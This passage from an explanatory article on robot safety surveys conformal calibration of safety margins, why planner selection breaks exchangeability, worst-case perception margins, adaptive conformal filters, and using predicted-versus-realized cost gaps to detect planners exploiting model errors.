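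The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes it informally as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. A planner breaks this condition by choosing the new case. Suppose a margin covers 90% of random motions, and a planner always picks the most overestimated of 20 motions with independent errors. The margin covers the chosen motion only if it covers all 20, which happens 12% of the time. With a 99.9% margin and 1,000 motions, the chosen motion is covered 37% of the time. Real planners don't rank motions by error alone, so their coverage should be better.

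One remedy is to reweight the calibration cases. If the planner is three times as likely as the random process to pick a certain kind of motion, cases with that motion count three times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these ratios are hard to calculate in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited the use of such methods. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with robots whose behavior changes how people around them move. Every update to the robot's policy breaks exchangeability, so the method enlarges the margin in proportion to how much the policy has changed. This requires a known limit on how strongly people react to such changes.

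Kwon and colleagues calibrated their arm planner, CROWS, on 100,000 random samples, but an optimizer then picked the motions, and they did not correct for that selection. The arm still had no collisions in 300 random scenes and 14 household ones. By the 3/*n* rule, the true collision rate in similar scenes is probably below 1%. This estimate comes from the trials, not from the conformal guarantee.

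### A margin for the worst viewpoint

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) found a way to keep the guarantee valid for any planner. Their four-legged robot used a pretrained network to draw boxes around chairs. The planner's route determines which views the network gets, so calibrating on one planner's views would not protect a robot that takes other routes.

Dixit and colleagues calibrated on whole rooms instead of single views. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they ran the detector from 2,000 positions and found the smallest enlargement that made its boxes cover every visible chair at every position. That enlargement was the room's score. The planner can choose its position but not its room, so a new room is still exchangeable with the calibration rooms. For an allowed failure rate of 15%, the basic formula would use the 341st smallest score. They used a slightly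 stricter rule to be 99% confident that their particular set of rooms was adequate.

The resulting margin was about 0.75 m on each side of a box, compared with 0.05 m for a method that averaged over positions. A margin that large could block most of a room, so the robot treated a place as occupied only if every view so far had marked it occupied. The blocked area shrank as the robot moved.

With the worst-case margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. With the averaged margin, it collided in 14% of rooms and mistook part of a chair for free space (a misdetection) in 54%. Dixit and colleagues then made the planner weight the remaining distance to the goal ten times as heavily. With the averaged margin, collisions fell to 2% even though the misdetection rate rose to 64%, so that margin's safety depended on the planner's settings. With the worst-case margin, the robot still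 had no collisions, and the misdetection rate was 2%.

The real robot was safe in 90% of 30 trials with the worst-case margin but hit a chair in half of the trials with the averaged margin. Thirty trials are too few to confirm that the true failure rate is below 15%. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stay still and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.

### Learning from errors during the run

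Cao and Bansal's filter adjusts the margin while the robot moves. After each step, it measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new camera image. It uses these distances to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and intervenes if that value is too low.

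The radius follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference:

*new α = α + λ × (target − miss)*

Here *α* is the share of past errors that may lie outside the radius, and *miss* is 1 if the latest error was outside it and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, a miss lowers *α* from 0.2 to 0.16, so the next radius covers about 84% of past errors instead of 80%. An error inside the radius raises *α* from 0.2 to 0.21, and the radius can shrink.

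The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images, their filter had the highest success rate. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware latent filter had fewer failures but often left the arm stalled.

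They also replayed recorded attempts by a real arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. With delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many of the failed attempts as the best of three other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for a robot that acted 15 times a second.

A filter that learns from errors has no data at the start, so Cao and Bansal begin with the largest permitted radius, which they set using recorded trajectories, and let it shrink as data arrive. This protects against a first failure if the model's errors are no worse than in those recordings, or if smaller errors precede the harm, as they did on the slippery patch. It would not help much against a planner that exploits a single flaw in an otherwise accurate model. If the model omits only a thin pole, for example, its predictions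 stay accurate and the radius shrinks until the collision, which produces the first large error. If the encoder also discards the pole, the filter may not detect an error even then.

The guarantee is also weak early on. It limits the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the vase task, that limit is 0.3 + 17/N after N steps, and it holds for 95% of trajectories like those in the recordings. The limit is above 100% for the first 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds, so it guarantees nothing in that period. After 100 steps, it is still 47%. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. They add that the filter's own recovery maneuvers can break exchangeability if the recordings contain no such maneuvers.

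### Comparing predicted and realized cost

The most direct sign of exploitation is the gap between a plan's predicted and realized cost. Exploitation widens that gap for the plans the planner chooses, and one can measure it without assuming anything about where the model's errors lie or whether other networks share them.

The gap still needs a baseline, because a model can underestimate the cost of every plan, whether or not a planner chose it. A useful baseline is the gap for plans that nobody optimized, which Liu and colleagues compared with the gap for chosen plans on their walking robot.

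If a robot records only whether it collided, engineers will be slow to discover that its model underestimates the chance of collision. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance for every chosen motion, and the true chance is 1%. The robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 motions without a collision, in which case the record would not reveal the error. Measured clearance is more informative. If the model predicts 20 cm of clearance and the arm passes 4 cm from an obstacle, engineers can detect the error without a collision.

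However, near misses don't always precede a collision. A car that drives through an undetected chain may have had accurate predictions at every earlier moment, so the realized cost reveals the error only when the damage occurs. Finding the error this late is acceptable when a simulated cheetah exceeds its speed limit, but not when a car hits a pedestrian. One vehicle's failure can protect the rest of a fleet only if engineers have time to act on it, and two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other.

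Logs from real driving also omit the plans that the planner rejected. Engineers can use the logs to measure how often chosen plans went wrong, but they have to run the rejected plans in a simulator to find out whether those would have gone wrong less often.
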